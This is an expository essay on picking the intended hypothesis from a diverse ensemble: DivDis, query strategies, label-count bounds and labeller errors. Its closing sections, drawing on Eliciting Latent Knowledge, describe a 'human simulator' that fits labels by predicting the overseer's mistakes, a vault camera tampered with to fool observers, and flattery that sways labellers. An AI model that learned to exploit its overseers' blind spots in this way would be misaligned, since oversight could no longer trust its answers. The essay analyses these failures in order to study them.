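# Selecting the intended hypothesis from a diverse ensemble

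## The choice to be made and the three ways of making it

In supervised machine learning, a designer supplies many inputs with their correct answers, or labels, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its answers match them. The designer hopes the resulting rule will also give correct answers on new inputs, but often several different rules fit the training data equally well. One response is to train an ensemble, a set of models that each follow a different rule, and then choose the model whose rule the designer intended. This choice requires information that the training labels do not contain. A person can supply it by labelling a few new inputs drawn at random, by labelling a few new inputs on which the models disagree, or by examining what each model relies on.

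### Cows on grass, camels on sand

A common illustration uses photographs of cows and camels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a collection where most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. A neural network trained on it fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because it reached a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use a stricter version, in which all the cows are on grass and all the camels are on sand. Two rules then fit the training data perfectly, one that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background. A single photograph of a cow in the desert would separate them, since the animal rule would label it "cow" and the background rule would label it "camel".

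The step from "most" to "all" matters because it removes two clues that the background is unreliable. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version, 80% of the cows in one batch of photographs stand in pastures, and 90% in another batch from a different country. The background rule therefore makes visible mistakes, and the percentage changes from batch to batch.

Training data are underspecified when several rules fit them equally well but disagree on other inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the word to the whole training procedure, which is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples of the same kind that were not used in training). They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many exact solutions.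 In systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, they found that choices as arbitrary as the random seed left held-out performance unchanged but altered performance on tests of other kinds of input. Lee and colleagues cite a collection of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in place as treatment. A classifier that has learned to spot drains does worse on patients whose treatment has not yet begun.

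Held-out accuracy cannot show which rule a model has learned. Lee and colleagues consider the set of all functions whose error on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. If error is the share of wrong answers, any two functions in the set differ on at most 2ε of the inputs, because they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. When ε is 1%, they give the same answer on at least 98 held-out photographs in 100, on average. When ε is zero, as for the cows and camels, they agree on all of them, so collecting more photographs of the same kind would not distinguish them.

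Lee and colleagues presented their method, DivDis, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. The first of its two stages builds the candidates, which are the members of the ensemble and all fit the training data. DivDis uses a multi-headed network, in which one shared body turns a picture into a list of numerical features and several small output layers, the heads, each turn those features into an answer. Each head is a candidate. This stage also needs target inputs, which come from the setting where the model will be used and are initially unlabelled. The training objective pushes every head towards correct answers on the training data and pushes the heads' answers on the target inputs towards statistical independence from one another.

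To produce variety, the training aims for independence rather than maximum disagreement, because a head that gave the opposite of another head's answer on every target input would disagree with it completely while relying on the same feature. The members of an ordinary ensemble, which train separately from different random starting points, have the opposite problem of agreeing too much, because each tends to learn the same simple rule.

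### Selection in DivDis

The second stage, which Lee and colleagues call disambiguation, is the selection of one candidate using information beyond the training labels. They prefer to do this by active querying, in which the labeller (the person or process that supplies labels for selection) labels only the target inputs that should separate the candidates best. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run every head on every target input x. Write fᵢ(x) for the output of head i, which with two classes can be the probability it assigns to "cow".
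2. Score each target input by the total distance between the heads' outputs, Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, where the sum runs over all pairs of different heads.
3. Rank the target inputs by this score and have the labeller label the m highest, with m far smaller than the number of target inputs.
4. Compute each head's accuracy on those m labels and keep the head with the highest accuracy.

For a photograph of a cow in the desert, suppose that the animal head gives "cow" a probability of 0.97 and the background head gives it 0.05, a distance of 0.92. For a cow on grass, the outputs might be 0.98 and 0.96, a distance of 0.02. Only the desert photograph goes to the labeller, because its distance is larger. The labeller answers "cow", which matches the animal head's answer but not the background head's, so the animal head is chosen. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on each disagreement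 input (a target input on which at least two candidates give different answers), so one correct label there is enough to rank the pair. The ranking is correct if the better head is also the one that is right on that input. Lee and colleagues report needing as little as a single label, although their default is two heads and 16 labels.

If four heads give firm answers, a two-against-two split contains four disagreeing pairs and a three-against-one split contains three, so the score favours even splits. This is sensible for a single question, because an even split rules out half of the heads whatever the answer. But the rule scores each input separately. If the m highest-scoring inputs all split the four heads into the same two pairs, the labels eliminate one pair and leave the other two heads tied. The score also does not depend on whether the labeller can tell the right answer, so a blurred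 photograph ranks as high as a sharp one if the heads' outputs are equally far apart on both.

Random querying drops the scoring and has the labeller label target inputs drawn at random. The draw does not depend on the heads, so the labelling can happen before anyone has trained them. But this method wastes labels on inputs that don't help choose between the heads. If one target photograph in twenty shows an animal on unusual ground, then on average nineteen of every twenty labels raise or lower both heads' scores together. Those nineteen still help estimate how accurate each head is on the target inputs as a whole. Labels on the most disputed inputs can rank the heads but do not give that estimate.

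Inspecting the heads on the training data requires no target labels. Lee and colleagues suggest visualization techniques such as Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that mattered most to a network's output. For a photograph of a cow on grass, two heads may both predict "cow" while Grad-CAM highlights the animal for one head and the grass for the other. A person who knows that the prediction should depend on the animal can then choose the right head from that photograph alone. If the training images come with boxes or outlines around the objects, a program can compare the highlighted regions with them instead.

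A labeller has to know what the photograph shows, whereas someone inspecting heads has to know which feature should determine the label and recognise it in the visualization. Recognising it is easy when the heads use features in different parts of the photograph. But if one head classifies animals by coat colour and another by shape, the highlights would be in much the same place, and the visualization would be of little use.

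According to Lee and colleagues, if all three methods find the best head, they differ only in label efficiency, because the head's accuracy is then the same. But the methods require different things of the person and can fail on different inputs, so they may not all find it.

### Asking which rule someone meant

The idea of asking a person to resolve an ambiguity is older than DivDis. Its stock example is a fable about a neural network that was supposed to detect enemy tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks were all taken on sunny days and those without tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on the website Arbital, retells the fable and contrasts the network with a human pupil, who might notice that several concepts fit the photographs and ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?"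 The pupil could describe the difference in words or produce new pictures that distinguish the concepts.

The page distinguishes this from the more familiar kind of query, which assumes the learned concept is correct and only locates its boundary. A classifier that had learned to detect brightness might show its user random fields of pixels at intermediate brightness levels. The user, unaware of what the classifier was testing, would answer "not tanks" each time, and the classifier would end up with a sharper threshold on the wrong feature. Labels alone therefore do not resolve this kind of ambiguity; the queries have to be examples that the two concepts classify differently. One way to find such examples is to look for inputs on which the heads disagree. The page also tentatively suggests blocking the concept that the algorithm has already learned and retraining to see whether it learns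 a substantially different one, which resembles the first stage of DivDis.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was sceptical in a comment on the Arbital page. He argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about two proposed classifications of an unfamiliar picture, so the question seemed to him to be about motivation rather than inductive ability. A reply on the page pointed out that this is circular, because a system still learning by induction what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot count on having already solved that problem. Christiano's objection has some force against the idea that a naive learner needs a human for every odd case. It does less to resolve the problem of selection, because the predicted answer is also information from beyond the training labels, and somebody must have reason to trust it.

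*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed this problem first among eight research topics, under the name inductive ambiguity identification. The aim was to build systems that detect when the training data leave a classification ambiguous, and that query the user only when necessary. The paper also includes a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that is similar to the tank story but better attested. His laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different insects on different days, and a classifier told the insects apart with remarkable accuracy by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

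Taylor and colleagues looked for tools in active learning, where the algorithm chooses which examples a human should label. Roughly, an active learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far and asks for labels that will rule some of them out. In their version of the fable, the sunny photographs show Soviet tanks and the cloudy ones American tanks, so the useful query is an American tank in sunshine. In a stricter framework, "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, the learner answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it returns a special symbol and a human supplies the label. Under certain conditions, this guarantees that the learner will make no critical errors after a limited number of queries.

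DivDis is less strict than that. It makes its m queries once and then keeps a single head, so it loses the disagreement between heads that might have flagged the next strange input. In exchange, it has a wider scope. Taylor and colleagues noted that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes of hypotheses, such as small finite sets. A neural network can represent vastly more functions than that, but DivDis reduces the choice to a handful of trained heads, which is again a small finite set.

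The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and the problem is called goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing one goal there can mean falling short of the other. Such a level serves the same purpose as the cow in the desert.

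### An absent candidate and an unpicked one

As Taylor and colleagues warned, KWIK guarantees hold only if one of the hypotheses in the set is correct, and selection from an ensemble has the same weakness. If none of the heads classifies by the animal, a photograph of a cow in the desert cannot help select one that does. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) states that in two-stage methods generally, the second stage can choose only among the hypotheses the first stage found. The intended candidate, which follows the rule the designers meant, may be absent from the ensemble or present but not selected, and the deployed model can make the same mistakes in either case.

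The intended hypothesis can be missing from the ensemble for several reasons. Lee and colleagues found that two heads were too few on a task with four features that all predicted the label. Adding heads does not always help, however. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement beyond two hypotheses in their experiments, where the problem was the choice of network and pretraining or the unlabelled inputs. They showed on a simple two-dimensional task that the independence objective of DivDis recovers the true rule when the misleading feature is unrelated to the label in the unlabelled inputs, but misses it when the two are inversely related. A rival objective that rewards outright disagreement fails in the first case and succeeds in the second.

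The missing rule may also depend on something the network does not represent. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the internal state of an agent trained on the coin game did not represent the coin at all. Heads reading from such a state would have no information about the coin.

Query by committee, an older method in active learning, has the same requirement. It uses a set of models to pick out the inputs on which they disagree, and *REALITrees* (2026) stresses that this committee must cover the full range of disagreement that the labelled data allow. It therefore enumerates every high-performing model of a given type instead of relying on random resampling for variety.

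The other failure is not picking the intended candidate when it is available, which can happen even without an ensemble. D'Amour and colleagues observe that a training procedure may return a different model even though a sound one was available, because nothing in its data distinguishes the two. In an ensemble, a researcher with enough trustworthy target labels to score every head can measure the lost accuracy. If the best head reaches 85% accuracy on the target inputs and the chosen head reaches 60%, the 25-point gap is selection error, meaning that the procedure picked a candidate other than the best one. If the best head also reaches only 60%, better selection would not improve accuracy.

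The two failures are harder to tell apart with only a few labels. With two heads and two classes, the heads' accuracies on disagreement inputs always add up to 100%. A result near 50–50 may mean that neither head follows the intended rule, or that the labels are poor. In either case, the DivDis procedure returns the head with the higher accuracy. Benoit and colleagues regard the first stage as the most critical, and to study it alone they assume an oracle that always chooses the best available hypothesis. In practice, a labeller must make that choice with a limited number of labels, some of which may be wrong.

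## Theory of how many correct labels are needed

When every label is correct, the number of labels needed to find the best head depends on how many heads there are, how much better the best one is than the rest, and which inputs the labeller sees. Lee and colleagues give a formula for this number when the labeller sees a random sample of the target inputs. The formula can give 98 when 14 labels would be enough, and most of the difference comes from inputs on which the heads agree.

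### The DivDis bound

A head's risk is the share of target inputs it gets wrong. Suppose there are N heads, and let Δ be the gap between the lowest risk and the second lowest. Let δ be the chance of picking the wrong head that the designer is willing to accept. Proposition 1 of the DivDis paper states that the following number of random labels is enough to pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ:

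m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

The derivation has five steps.

1. Label m random target inputs and record the share that each head gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it puts the chance that a head's recorded share misses its true risk by ε or more at no more than 2 exp(−2mε²).
2. Set ε to Δ/2, which turns this limit into 2 exp(−mΔ²/2).
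3. Add the limits for all N heads. The chance that at least one estimate misses by Δ/2 or more is at most 2N exp(−mΔ²/2).
4. If no estimate misses by that much, the best head's estimated risk lies below the midpoint between the two lowest true risks, and every other head's estimate lies above it. The best head therefore wins.
5. Set 2N exp(−mΔ²/2) equal to δ and solve for m.

The fourth step of the published proof has "superset" where it should have "subset", but the formula is correct once the word is fixed. The event of failing to select the best head is a subset of the event that some estimate misses by more than Δ/2, because a failure requires such a miss. Some misses cause no failure, since the estimate for a very poor head can be far off without changing which head is selected. The direction matters because an upper bound on the probability of an event also applies to its subsets, but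 gives no useful bound for its supersets.

For two heads, a gap of 0.3 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 2(ln 4 − ln 0.05)/0.09, which rounds up to 98 labels. For twenty heads, it gives 149. The number of labels grows only logarithmically with the number of heads, but it grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap to 0.15 raises the two-head figure from 98 to 390.

### Why two heads usually need fewer

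Part of the excess comes from treating the heads separately. Proposition 1 bounds the chance that either head's estimate is too high or too low, but the choice is wrong only if the better head doesn't get more labels right than the other. Each label can be scored +1 if only the better head is right, −1 if only the other head is right, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is Δ, and by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average score is zero or less is at most exp(−mΔ²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ², or 67 labels instead of 98.

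Most of the remaining excess arises because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, −1 to +1, and so allows for much more variation than there is when most scores are zero. With two heads and two classes, a score is zero exactly when the heads agree. Let θ be the share of target inputs on which they disagree, and p the share of those on which the better head is right. Only the better head is right on a share θp of target inputs, and only the other is right on a share θ(1 − p), so Δ = θ(2p − 1).

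Suppose the heads disagree on half the inputs and the better head is right on 80% of those. Then Δ is 0.5 × 0.6, which is again 0.3. If the labeller labels seven disagreement inputs drawn at random, the worse head is selected only if it is right on at least four of them, which has a probability of 3.3% under the binomial distribution. With five labels, the probability is 5.8%. Random querying takes 14 labels on average to collect seven disagreement inputs. With exactly 14 random labels, the chance of error is 4.5% rather than 3.3%, because the number of disagreement inputs among them varies.

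If the better head is right on every disagreement input, one label on such an input is enough. For three pairs of heads with the same gap of 0.3, the table gives the smallest number of labels that keeps the chance of picking the worse head to 5% or less, with a coin flip to settle ties.

| Heads disagree on (θ) | Better head right on those (p) | Δ²/θ | Labels on random disagreement inputs | Labels on random target inputs | Proposition 1 |
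|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 0.30 | 1 | 7 | 98 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.18 | 7 | 14 | 98 |
| 100% | 65% | 0.09 | 29 | 29 | 98 |

The difficulty of the choice therefore depends on more than the gap. *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (Karimi, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) uses Δ²/θ to measure how hard it is to separate a rival from the best model, where θ is the probability that exactly one of the two is right. When inputs arrive one at a time, the paper's bound on the chance of misidentifying the best model depends on the rival with the smallest Δ²/θ. In the table, the number of random labels roughly doubles each time Δ²/θ halves. With more than two classes, θ can be smaller than the rate of disagreement, because two heads can give different wrong answers. A label on such an input does not change the difference between their scores.

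These calculations accept a small risk of error. Being certain which head is more accurate on a fixed collection of target inputs requires far more labels. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) gives a test for whether the labels collected so far determine the winner, whatever the remaining labels are. When comparing the accuracy of two heads, the test is whether the leader's margin exceeds the number of disagreement inputs still unlabeled. For example, suppose two heads disagree on 500 of 1,000 target photographs, and the better head is right on 400 of those 500. If the disagreements are labeled in random order, the better head's margin grows by about 0.6 per label, so the test is satisfied after about 313 labels. No order could satisfy it with fewer than 250. With only seven randomly chosen disagreement labels, the same head would be selected about 97% of the time.

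Inputs on which the heads agree are irrelevant only when the designer compares heads by accuracy. Kuboyama also studies classifiers that first answer the cases they are most confident about and leave the rest to someone else. Two such classifiers can make identical predictions yet differ in quality, because one is more confident about its mistakes. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labels on disagreement inputs were enough to decide every comparison by accuracy, but none by a measure that penalises confident errors more heavily.

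### Many candidates

In Proposition 1, going from one rival head to nineteen raises the number of labels needed only from 98 to 149, because each label tests all the heads at once. The number grows much faster when each test covers only one candidate, as in best-arm identification. In this statistical problem, the goal is to find the best of several options, called arms, by sampling one arm at a time. *Open Problem* (2016), a note on the subject, cites a lower bound by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, under which the number of samples must be at least proportional to ln(1/δ) times the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all the inferior arms, where Δᵢ is how far arm i falls short of the best. This bound is 19 times as large for nineteen equally close rivals as for one.

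More samples are needed than that lower bound implies, and Chen and Li conjectured that the extra number depends on how the gaps are spread. Two recent papers offer proofs, *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture* (2026) and *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026). Neither result transfers directly to choosing a head. The bandit setting does match the version of model selection in *Active Model Selection* (Madani, 2012), where each probe evaluates one model on a random instance. Finding the best order of probes in that version is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

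A closer match treats each input as an arm and each classifier as the set of inputs it labels positive. *A New Perspective on Pool-Based Active Classification and False-Discovery Control* (2020) makes this connection and derives bounds that show how much each example contributes to the total number of labels needed. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) builds on the same reduction. Under this reduction, one label helps compare every pair of classifiers that disagree on that input. An input on which two classifiers agree cancels out of their comparison, as it did with two heads.

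If one candidate is perfect, choosing inputs one at a time can require far fewer labels than random sampling. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyses a greedy halving procedure. It queries the input that splits the remaining candidates most evenly between the two possible answers, discards every candidate that the label contradicts, and repeats until one is left. If an even split is always available, each label halves the set, so about log₂ N labels are enough for N candidates, or three labels for eight candidates and five for twenty. No method can guarantee fewer, because a two-way answer can always leave at least half the candidates.

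An even split is not always possible. It is possible when the candidates differ only in where they draw a line along a single scale, such as the darkness of the animal's coat, because a coat near the middle of the remaining lines divides them in half. Nowak proves that the number of queries stays proportional to log N more generally, provided that one can move between inputs while changing only a few candidates' answers at each step and that, on some mix of inputs, every candidate gives the two answers about equally often. But if each wrong candidate errs only on an input of its own, where all the others are right, each query removes at most one candidate, so twenty candidates can take 19 queries.

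Near-duplicates increase the number of labels needed. Suppose ten of twenty heads are close copies of the animal rule, one of them perfect, and the other ten are close copies of the background rule. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert eliminates the ten background heads. If each of the nine imperfect animal heads fails on its own rare kind of photograph, removing them takes up to nine more labels.

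With random querying, the labeller must also wait for those rare photographs to come up. Suppose there are 20 heads and the best two disagree on 2% of inputs, with the better one right on 80% of those. The gap is 0.012, and Proposition 1 requires about 93,000 labels. Most of these labels would be wasted, because picking the second-best head lowers accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. A designer who would accept any head within a tolerance τ of the best can replace Δ with τ in the formula, and the same derivation works. For τ = 0.1 and 20 heads, this gives 1,337 labels, however close the near-duplicates are.

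A query with more than two possible answers can remove more than half of the candidates. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies systems in which neural networks recognise concepts and logical rules combine them. A reasoning shortcut is an unintended assignment of concepts to network outputs that satisfies all the rules. In the paper's example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and fourth digits to add up to 3, and the second and third to add up to 3. Eight assignments that use every digit once satisfy both rules. One of them is the intended assignment, so the other seven are shortcuts.

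Takemura and colleagues' greedy rule queries the output to which the remaining candidates assign the most different digits, then discards every candidate that the answer contradicts. In the example, if the answer for the first output is 0, only the assignments (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3) remain, and querying the second output decides between them. Two queries are enough whatever the answers are, and no method could guarantee fewer, because one query has only four possible answers and there are eight candidates. They prove that the rule never needs more queries than the number of shortcuts or the number of outputs on which the candidates differ, whichever is smaller. For the best case they give log₂ of the number of candidates, which would be three queries here. That would be correct if each answer removed about half the candidates, but the first answer in their example removes three quarters.

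The greedy rule counts the different answers to a query and ignores how many candidates give each one. With eight candidates, it would choose a query that splits them six, one and one over a query that splits them four and four, although the even split leaves fewer candidates in the worst case and on average. When heads have two classes, every input they disagree on has two different answers, so the rule scores an even split the same as a split where only one head disagrees with the rest. The DivDis score does favour even splits, but the greedy rule has the advantage of using the previous answers to choose each query, as halving does.

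A larger weakness of elimination is that it can discard the intended candidate, which may be the best available without being perfect. If the best of twenty heads is right on 80% of the inputs that halving selects, and its errors are independent, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five eliminations. A labeller's mistake can also eliminate it. The usual remedy is to lower a candidate's weight after a wrong answer instead of discarding it.

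*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses such weights in a method called Model Selector. The method assumes that the best model errs independently on each input, with the same probability ε. After each label, the weight of a model that was right grows by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε relative to that of a model that was wrong, which is a factor of 9 when ε is 0.1. The method then queries the input whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. Okanovic and colleagues found that the method could overreact to individual labels when ε was set to the best model's actual error rate, and that larger values worked better.

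### When the chosen inputs are unrepresentative

Proposition 1 applies only to random samples. Active querying chooses inputs where the heads' outputs are far apart, and the best head on those inputs may not be the best on the full set of target inputs. The seven-label calculation also assumed random draws, in its case from the disagreement inputs. If the better head is right on 80% of the disagreement inputs overall but on only 40% of those with the highest scores, a majority over seven labels from the high-scoring group picks the worse head 71% of the time. More labels from that group make the error more likely.

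An example with three heads shows how this can happen. One head classifies by the animal's shape, one by the background and one by the colour of the coat. The target set has 1,000 photographs of four kinds. With three heads, the DivDis score is twice the difference between the highest and lowest outputs, so it is largest where two heads give opposite answers with high confidence.

| Kind of photograph | Number | Shape head | Background head | Colour head | Score |
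|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical animal on its usual ground | 700 | right | right | right | near 0 |
| Sand-coloured cow on sand | 180 | right | wrong | wrong | 1.76 |
| Dark cow on sand | 80 | right | wrong | right | 1.66 |
| Dark cow on sand, seen from above | 40 | wrong | wrong | right | 1.96 |

The shape head labels 960 photographs correctly, the colour head 820 and the background head 700. With the default budget of 16 labels, DivDis queries only photographs taken from above. The colour head gets all 16 right and the other two get none, so DivDis returns the colour head, which is 14 percentage points less accurate than the shape head. The next 24 labels would also come from photographs taken from above and would seem to confirm the choice. The sand-coloured cows come next, and the shape head catches up only at the 80th label.

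Random querying does better here. The shape and colour heads differ on 220 photographs, and the shape head is right on 180 of them. A majority vote over five random photographs from that group picks the wrong head 4.5% of the time, and collecting those five takes about 23 random labels on average. The 80 dark cows photographed from the side don't help choose between these two heads, although they do count against the background head. Kuboyama likewise notes that with three or more candidates, a label that helps against one rival may be useless against another.

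The error is the difference between two averages. Let d(x) be +1 if only the shape head is right on photograph x, −1 if only the colour head is, and 0 otherwise. Labels on randomly chosen photographs estimate the average of d(x) over all the photographs, which is (180 − 40)/1,000 = 0.14. If the labeller instead sees photograph x with probability q(x), the labels estimate the weighted average Σ q(x)d(x) / Σ q(x). When q(x) is positive only for photographs taken from above, that average is −1, so extra labels bring the estimate closer to −1 rather than 0.14.

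Halving assumes that one head is right on every disagreement input, and in that case no choice of inputs can produce this error. The risk arises when the best head's mistakes are concentrated on inputs with high scores. Model Selector rules this out by assuming that errors are equally likely and independent. Okanovic and colleagues define the best model as the most accurate one on the whole pool, but their method returns the most accurate one on the inputs it chose to label. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller probabilistic model that relates classifiers, categories and data points, but its conclusions about unlabeled inputs still depend on that model being right.

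One way to avoid the error is to draw at random from the inputs on which any heads disagree. The inputs left out affect every head's score equally, so the expected ranking stays the same while the gaps grow. In the example, the shape head is right on 87% of the 300 disagreement photographs and the colour head on 40%, which raises the gap from 0.14 to 0.47. For three heads and a 5% chance of failure, the bound in Proposition 1 then falls from 489 labels to 44. In general, if a share s of the target inputs are disagreement inputs, drawing only from them multiplies the bound by s².

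Another way is to keep favouring some inputs and correct for it afterwards. Karimi and colleagues request the label of each incoming input with a probability q that depends on how much the label could matter, and weight each recorded error by 1/q. Each model's estimated number of errors is then correct on average, except for errors on inputs that all the models get wrong, which cannot affect the ranking.

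Suppose the labeller sees each photograph taken from above with probability 0.4 and every other disagreement input with probability 0.05. On average, this gives 16 labels for photographs taken from above and 13 for the other inputs. In the raw counts, the colour head leads the shape head by 20 correct answers to 13. Weighting each error by 1/q, where q is the probability that the labeller sees that input, gives the shape head 16/0.4 = 40 errors and the colour head 9/0.05 = 180, which are their true totals. The weighted estimate is noisier, since a single error on a rarely queried photograph counts as 20 errors.

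The correction requires every disagreement input to have some chance of being queried, so Karimi and colleagues set a minimum probability. DivDis labels only the m highest-scoring inputs and gives the others no chance of being queried, so no weighting of its labels can make up for the missing evidence.

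## Theory of choosing with wrong or missing labels

The label counts above assume a labeller who is always right. If the labeller makes occasional random mistakes, the better head still tends to win, but the choice takes more labels. If the mistakes follow a pattern that one of the heads has also learned, the labels can favour the wrong head, and extra labels make the wrong choice more certain.

### Random and systematic mistakes

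As before, let p be the share of disagreement inputs on which the better of two heads is right. Suppose the labeller gives the wrong answer on a share e of these inputs, regardless of which head is right. With two classes, the better head matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

For p = 0.8, the table gives the number of labels on random disagreement inputs needed to reduce the chance of picking the worse head to about 5%.

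| Labeller's error rate (e) | Better head matches the label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 7 |
| 10% | 74% | 11 |
| 30% | 62% | about 45 |
| 40% | 56% | about 185 |
| 60% | 44% | no number is enough |

The gap between the shares of labels that the two heads match is (2p − 1)(1 − 2e), where e is the label error rate. Random mistakes therefore multiply the gap by 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2e)². When e exceeds one half, the gap changes sign. At an error rate of 60%, a majority vote picks the worse head 63% of the time with 7 labels, 79% with 45 labels, and 96% with 201 labels.

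Having three people label each photograph is an inefficient way to handle random mistakes. If each person errs independently 30% of the time, their majority errs 21.6% of the time, but reaching the same 5% risk takes more than 60 labels in total, compared with about 45 if each label goes to a new photograph.

A designer cannot determine e from the labels alone. The formula gives 44% both for a head that is right on 80% of the disagreement inputs when the labeller errs on 60% of them, and for a head that is right on 20% when the labeller errs on 40%. The designer therefore needs outside evidence that the labeller is usually right on the disagreement inputs. A low error rate on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of that, because the heads disagree on unusual ones.

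Labelling mistakes do more damage when they depend on the input. Suppose the animal head and the background head disagree on 100 photographs, and the animal head is right on 80 of them. If a labeller makes 40 mistakes spread evenly across the photographs, the animal head still matches 56 labels. If instead the labeller mislabels distant animals on sand as camels, and all 40 mistakes fall on photographs that the animal head gets right, the animal head matches only 40 labels and the background head matches 60. Thirty such mistakes are enough for a tie. A second labeller who judges distant animals the same way would repeat this systematic error.

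### A candidate that predicts the labeller

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the extreme case. Their imaginary SmartVault is a building full of sensors and motors that guards a diamond. A trained predictor takes the camera's view so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. A plan may lead to a video of a diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is safe, or because someone has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. To tell these cases apart, the designers add an output head that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The labels come from people who watch videos of plans that are simple enough to follow.

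Two candidates for this head fit the labels. The truthful candidate, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the predictor's internal representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, this candidate finds the points that hold the diamond and checks whether they lie in the vault or in a robber's bag. The labeller-predicting candidate, or human simulator, takes only the plan and the video, predicts what a person would conclude from them, and outputs that conclusion.

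The labeller-predicting candidate matches every label this person gives. The truthful candidate matches them too, except when the video misleads the person, so the two candidates disagree only on inputs that the person labels wrongly. In the formula above, p and e are both 1, and the truthful candidate matches none of the labels on disagreement inputs.

This result assumes that the labels all come from the person whose answers the candidate predicts, or from people who make the same mistakes, and that this person sees no evidence that the candidate leaves out. It also assumes that the candidate predicts the mistakes, which it can do for those caused by an illusion but not for random slips of the finger. If random slips reverse 10% of the labels, the truthful candidate matches about 10% of the labels on disagreement inputs, and still loses. A real model might predict people less well, and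 the labels could contradict it wherever it predicts wrongly.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, because choosing between the candidates is a problem even when every label is correct. If people label only videos they understand, the candidates fit every label equally well, and it is not obvious which of them training would find. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider the worst case. They assume that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. They show that the bad outcome is possible but do not estimate how likely it is.

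A preference for simpler models might decide between the two candidates, but it could favour either one. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* compares them by how much information is needed to specify each. The truthful candidate has to translate the model's internal statements into ordinary language. The labeller-predicting candidate seems simpler, because it can treat a question as a string of characters and look up the model's prediction of a person's reply. A model that already represents people may also contain most of the translation, and according to the post, it is very plausible that this removes the difference. But if the model represents people neuron by neuron, the translation may be hard to extract, and if it represents how people reason, the translation may include their mistakes.

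### Test cases that a person can still label

One proposal is to have the system devise new inputs on which its candidates disagree and which are simple enough for the labeller to judge. Suppose one candidate rates answers by their quality and another gives extra credit for flattery. Subtle flattery may influence the labeller as well, so labels on ordinary answers could favour the second candidate. The system could instead pair a correct, blunt answer with a wrong one full of crude compliments. The labeller would prefer the correct answer despite the compliments, and that label would count against the candidate that rewards flattery.

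The candidates must give different answers to such a test case, and the labeller's answer must be right. The cow in the desert meets both conditions. But no input meets both if the unwanted candidate predicts this labeller perfectly, because the labeller is then wrong wherever that candidate disagrees with the truthful one. For example, the unwanted candidate would predict that subtle flattery works on the labeller and that crude flattery does not, so it would agree with the truthful candidate about the crude case.

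The remaining option is to improve the labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person operate the SmartVault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose a person could think of 100 software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A candidate that predicts the observer's conclusion will get this case wrong, while the truthful candidate will get it right.

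The operator's labels do not rule out a candidate that predicts what a more careful observer, who checks all 100 vulnerabilities, would conclude. On the labeled examples, this candidate fails only when the predictor itself misses the tampering, and then the truthful candidate fails too. The two would give different answers about an attack that uses physics no person understands, but no operator could stage or label such an attack.

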